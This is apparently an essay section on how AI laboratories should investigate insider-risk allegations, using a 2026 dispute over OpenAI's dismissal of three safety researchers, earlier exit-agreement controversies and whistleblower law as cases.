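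If the log doesn't settle the concern, the laboratory needs an investigator with no friendship, reporting line or financial interest that would favour either result. When the accused is an executive, the investigator should work for directors whom the executive didn't appoint. The laboratory's usual employment lawyers are a poor choice for a serious case, since their job is to protect the laboratory if someone sues.

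The accused then receives each allegation in writing, with the evidence for it, and has several days to answer and to name people who can support her account. The laboratory can usually leave out the reporter's name. Someone other than the investigator makes the decision, because an investigator who has spent a month building a case may be reluctant to drop it. Most American employers don't have to offer any of this, since they can usually dismiss people without giving a reason. A laboratory should offer it anyway, because the accused often knows something that nobody else thought to ask about.

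A laboratory sometimes needs to suspend a colleague's access before it has finished investigating. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that someone who can copy the model weights is planning to steal them, and that a real thief would have a 10 per cent chance of succeeding during a two-week investigation. If losing the weights would cost $1 billion, leaving the person's access in place has an expected cost of $5 million, while suspending it might cost $20,000 in delayed work. But if the laboratory dismissed everyone on evidence this weak, it would dismiss 19 innocent people for each guilty one. It should suspend access quickly and privately, keep the person on full pay, set a date for review, and wait for much stronger evidence before punishing anyone.

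The punishment should depend on what the person did and whether she meant to. If she misunderstood an unclear rule, the laboratory should mainly fix the rule. Carelessness might justify a warning or narrower access. Deliberately deceiving colleagues about something serious can justify dismissal, and the laboratory should report a theft to the police.

Protecting the person who reported the concern takes longer than the investigation. To check for retaliation, a director can compare the reporter's pay, reviews and assignments with those of similar colleagues for a year or two afterwards. This won't catch all retaliation in a close-knit field, where the accused's friends may sit on a grant committee or run the organisation where the reporter next applies for a job. A funder could help by asking grantees how they handle complaints and by letting people report retaliation to it directly.

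### The cost of accusing the wrong person

The FBI investigated Brian Kelley, an innocent CIA employee, instead of Hanssen. Agents found a jogging map in his home with times marked on it and took it for a record of secret meetings. Kelley passed a polygraph test, and when the FBI sent a man posing as a foreign agent to warn him to flee, he reported the visit. Investigators took his calm as a sign that he was an exceptionally skilled spy. He spent well over a year on leave, and agents told members of his family that he was a traitor. The FBI cleared him only after a Russian source supplied material that pointed to Hanssen.

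A hearing alone wouldn't have protected Kelley, because the investigators treated every answer as evidence against him. It would have helped if they had written down at the start what evidence would clear him, and if someone outside the team had held them to it. Their mistake also left the real spy free to continue spying.

False accusations at a laboratory would usually do less damage, but they may not be rare. NAVEX, a company that runs reporting systems for employers, found that its customers typically substantiated about 45 per cent of the reports they closed in 2023. Most of the rest were probably honest mistakes or too vague to prove, and some were presumably true. So a laboratory shouldn't punish people just because their reports turn out to be wrong. It can punish someone for making up an accusation, but only with strong evidence that they lied. Otherwise honest people will be afraid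 to report anything they can't prove.

When an investigation clears someone, the laboratory should restore her access the same day and put the result in writing. If colleagues knew about the accusation, she should decide whether they hear about the outcome. She shouldn't learn who reported her unless a legal process requires it, since even an innocent person may want revenge.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

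Around 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR when it investigated the attack on Hugging Face. Balesni had worked on the same investigation and was also trying to get AI companies to agree to keep their models "monitorable", meaning that people can still check a model by reading its written reasoning. Wang co-led the programme that produced OpenAI's safety cases, structured arguments that a model is safe enough to use.

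OpenAI said at the time that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures and had broken "the trust essential to our work" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). On 9 October it said that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out (ABC News, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

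OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct. It told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) also quotes an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." OpenAI said it remained committed to bringing in outside evaluators.

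Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their account on 8 October in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They wrote that they didn't believe they had ever dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They said OpenAI was still writing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation during it, and that Korbak made every effort to follow them as they stood. They also said Balesni checked with his managers, removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them, and discussed his work with board members and senior executives, whom he understood to support it.

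Wang, by contrast, had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting, and she says she asked IT to remove the access when she no longer needed it. IT didn't, and she couldn't remove it herself. Her inbox showed both accounts' messages together. The letter says she opened a sensitive email by accident, told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to end the access.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR, an outside evaluator. Balesni wrote that the reason he heard on his exit call was that he had been talking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denies. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

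More details came out later that month. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones. It found that the researchers had turned on disappearing messages in Signal, an encrypted messaging app, for their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack.

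On 29 October, 20 Democratic members of the House of Representatives wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. They called the three "apparent whistleblowers" and asked him to promise not to dismiss staff for sharing safety information. They also asked him to say by 13 November what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else who had raised safety concerns.

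The lawmakers' letter also cites a New York Times report that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move quickly for the models to ship on time. If so, the executives had a reason to want the warning to be wrong. But the letter doesn't say that either employee was one of the three people OpenAI dismissed, so this isn't evidence about why it dismissed them.

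### What the two sides agree on

Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed the three and that contact with METR was part of Korbak's job. Both say they want outside evaluators to keep working with the company. In the memo, OpenAI's research leader "strongly" agreed with the three researchers' recommendations, which included keeping models monitorable and supporting open discussion with outside safety groups. Wang accepts that she opened an email meant for someone else.

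Korbak and colleagues disagree with OpenAI about whether the three broke any rules, whether the rules were clear, and why the company acted. OpenAI calls its policies "clear", while Korbak and colleagues say the policies were changing from week to week and that conduct the company considered normal one month became grounds for dismissal the next. Both could be partly right, because a rule against giving secrets to outsiders can be clear without specifying how much a researcher may tell an invited investigator.

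The three also deny a rumour that they leaked a story about OpenAI's Astra model to the technology publication The Information, and say the story harmed their own work. They had heard an allegation about a shared memo written for the board, but say OpenAI never raised the allegation with them. OpenAI hasn't publicly made either accusation. If a company relied on an allegation like the one about the memo without hearing the response of the people accused, it would skip the step most likely to expose a mistake.

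### Two views of the same belief

OpenAI's account describes a risk that any mission-driven laboratory should take seriously. People who believe humanity's safety depends on their work may feel closer to like-minded researchers elsewhere than to their own company's lawyers. The three wrote that OpenAI's mission had been central to their lives, and they defended "high-trust, high-bandwidth" work with outsiders. Someone may tell a friend who shares their purpose an unpublished detail without thinking of it as a leak. The company may have good reasons to keep it secret, since a competitor could use it or a foreign government could be reading the friend's messages.

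This would make the three an example of the insider who breaks rules for the cause, but only if OpenAI is right about what they did. Even then, they may have broken rules without deceiving anyone. OpenAI has publicly accused them of mishandling information and breaching trust, but hasn't said what, if anything, they lied about. If Balesni told his managers what he was sharing, he may have shown poor judgement, but he didn't deceive them.

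The researchers' account describes the opposite risk, that managers could use an insider-risk programme against staff whose warnings are inconvenient. Such a programme lets a company search messages, remove people at short notice and refuse to explain why, on security grounds. Colleagues would have no way to tell retaliation from a real security case. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026) describes the three as having fought to keep the workings of AI systems visible and to let outsiders examine them. They may have been troublesome employees for a company under pressure to release models. But people who argue for more contact with outsiders also have more opportunities to tell them too much, so we would expect a dismissed employee to fit this description whichever account is true.

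The dismissals can reduce reporting even if they were justified. Wang wrote that the dismissals signalled to remaining staff that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next". Employees who can't tell whether a colleague lost his job for leaking or for complaining may avoid both.

### Evidence that would separate the two accounts

The disappearing messages are weak evidence. If, to use invented numbers, 80 per cent of leakers and 60 per cent of honest safety researchers use them, finding them raises the odds of a leak by only a third. Automatic deletion has probably also removed some messages that could have cleared the researchers. If the company required staff to keep records of work discussions, the finding would be more serious, but as evidence of breaking that rule, not of leaking.

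Other evidence would be much more useful.

| Evidence | Supports OpenAI's account if | Supports the researchers' account if |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules | They forbade this conduct before it happened | OpenAI wrote or changed them afterwards |
| Surviving messages | They contain secrets that METR or others had no permission to see | They contain only approved material |
| Managers' replies | Managers objected or didn't know | Managers approved |
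| Start of the investigation | It began with a suspected leak | It began after a dispute about safety |
| Similar cases | Others lost their jobs for the same conduct | Less critical staff kept theirs |

The IT department's records could largely settle Wang's case. They should show when she asked the department to remove her access, how often she opened the executive's messages, and whether she reported the mistake as quickly as she says. Dismissing her for that one email looks disproportionate if the records match her account, but her explanation would be hard to believe if they showed that she had opened dozens of the executive's messages over several months. OpenAI might also have had other reasons that it didn't give her.

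The comparison with similar cases is probably the most informative, because both accounts could be true. The three might have broken a rule that everybody in their position broke, and OpenAI might have enforced it only against them. An investigator who checked only whether they broke the rule would then answer that correctly but miss the retaliation.

METR declined to comment to NPR, and outsiders can't see most of this evidence. OpenAI's independent directors could give it to an investigator with no ties to the company's management or to the three researchers' friends. The investigator could publish a conclusion on each allegation without revealing secrets. OpenAI may also owe former employees some privacy, but the three could waive it. Balesni has publicly invited the company to write to them with specific concerns.

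### The 2024 dispute over exit agreements

OpenAI had faced accusations of silencing its staff before. In May 2024 Vox reported that the company was asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it or disclose the agreement, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, said he believed he was giving up about 85 per cent of his family's net worth.

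Altman apologised and said he hadn't known about the threat to people's shares. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI the power to take back shares. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares and wouldn't do so. It removed the clause from its standard exit papers and released most former employees from their promises. In July of that year, Anthropic said some of its own severance agreements had contained similar terms and that it wouldn't enforce them.

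In June 2024 more than a dozen current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The letter argued that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). Its signatories complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns outside their companies, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. They wanted companies to give up non-disparagement agreements and let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They also wanted protection for staff who went public after other routes had failed, which is harder for a company to accept because it can't undo the disclosure of a secret.

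Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal from OpenAI that spring resembles the 2026 case more closely. He said he had sent board members a memo criticising the company's security. He also said the leak OpenAI dismissed him for was a planning document he had shared with three outside researchers after removing sensitive details. OpenAI denied that his concerns had led to his dismissal. In *OpenAI #8*, the blogger thezvi thought the story looked bad for the company if true and complete, but warned that readers had heard only Aschenbrenner's side.

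Two disputes of this kind in less than three years suggest that OpenAI's staff and managers still understood the rules on outside contact differently. They don't show that OpenAI retaliates, since a large company that guards valuable secrets will sometimes dismiss people for sharing them. The main change since 2024 is in what people may say after they leave. The three researchers were able to publish a detailed letter within about a week of losing their jobs. OpenAI has also published its policy on raising concerns, which few AI companies had done by mid-2025, but such a policy helps only if staff believe the company will follow it.

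### What the law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects AI company employees who report dangers if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the act. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Ordinary disagreements about research wouldn't qualify, and contractors aren't covered.

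The largest developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports, update each person who makes a report every month, and brief their directors and officers at least every quarter. If a report accuses a director or officer, the company must leave that person out of the briefing. The law already requires part of the procedure described above, at least for these companies.

An employee who sues under SB 53 has to show that a protected report contributed to the dismissal. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. This could help with the hardest part of the OpenAI case, which is that the company holds most of the evidence about its own motives.

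But SB 53 protects reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, which doesn't include METR or Redwood Research. If the three raised a sufficiently serious danger with their managers, the law may protect them. It probably doesn't protect what they told outside evaluators, even though those evaluators may be best able to judge whether a concern is right.

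European Union rules cover more people, including contractors, job applicants and former staff, though they are more useful to staff in Dublin or Paris than to those in San Francisco. Employers with at least 50 workers must have an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and tell the person who made it what they have done about it, normally within three months. Since August 2026 the rules have explicitly covered breaches of the EU's AI Act. If a worker suffers after reporting, the law presumes retaliation unless the employer can show otherwise. The accused keep the presumption of innocence, the right to a hearing and confidentiality during the investigation. The rules also require penalties for people who knowingly report falsehoods.

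In the United States, senators from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would cover contractors as well as employees, and let them report serious AI dangers to regulators, Congress or their own managers. Someone who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department and later go to court. Remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay. Employers couldn't make people sign these rights away. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the new session begins in January 2027, supporters will have to introduce it again.

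The federal bill wouldn't clearly protect conversations with private evaluators either, so for now each laboratory has to write its own rule. The rule should specify which outside organisations staff may talk to, what they may share and on which recorded channel, and the name of someone who can approve an exception within a few hours when an investigation is moving quickly. A researcher who followed the rule could defend herself with the record, and the company would have a clear case against someone who ignored it. The three dismissed researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, and OpenAI has said it agrees with their recommendations.
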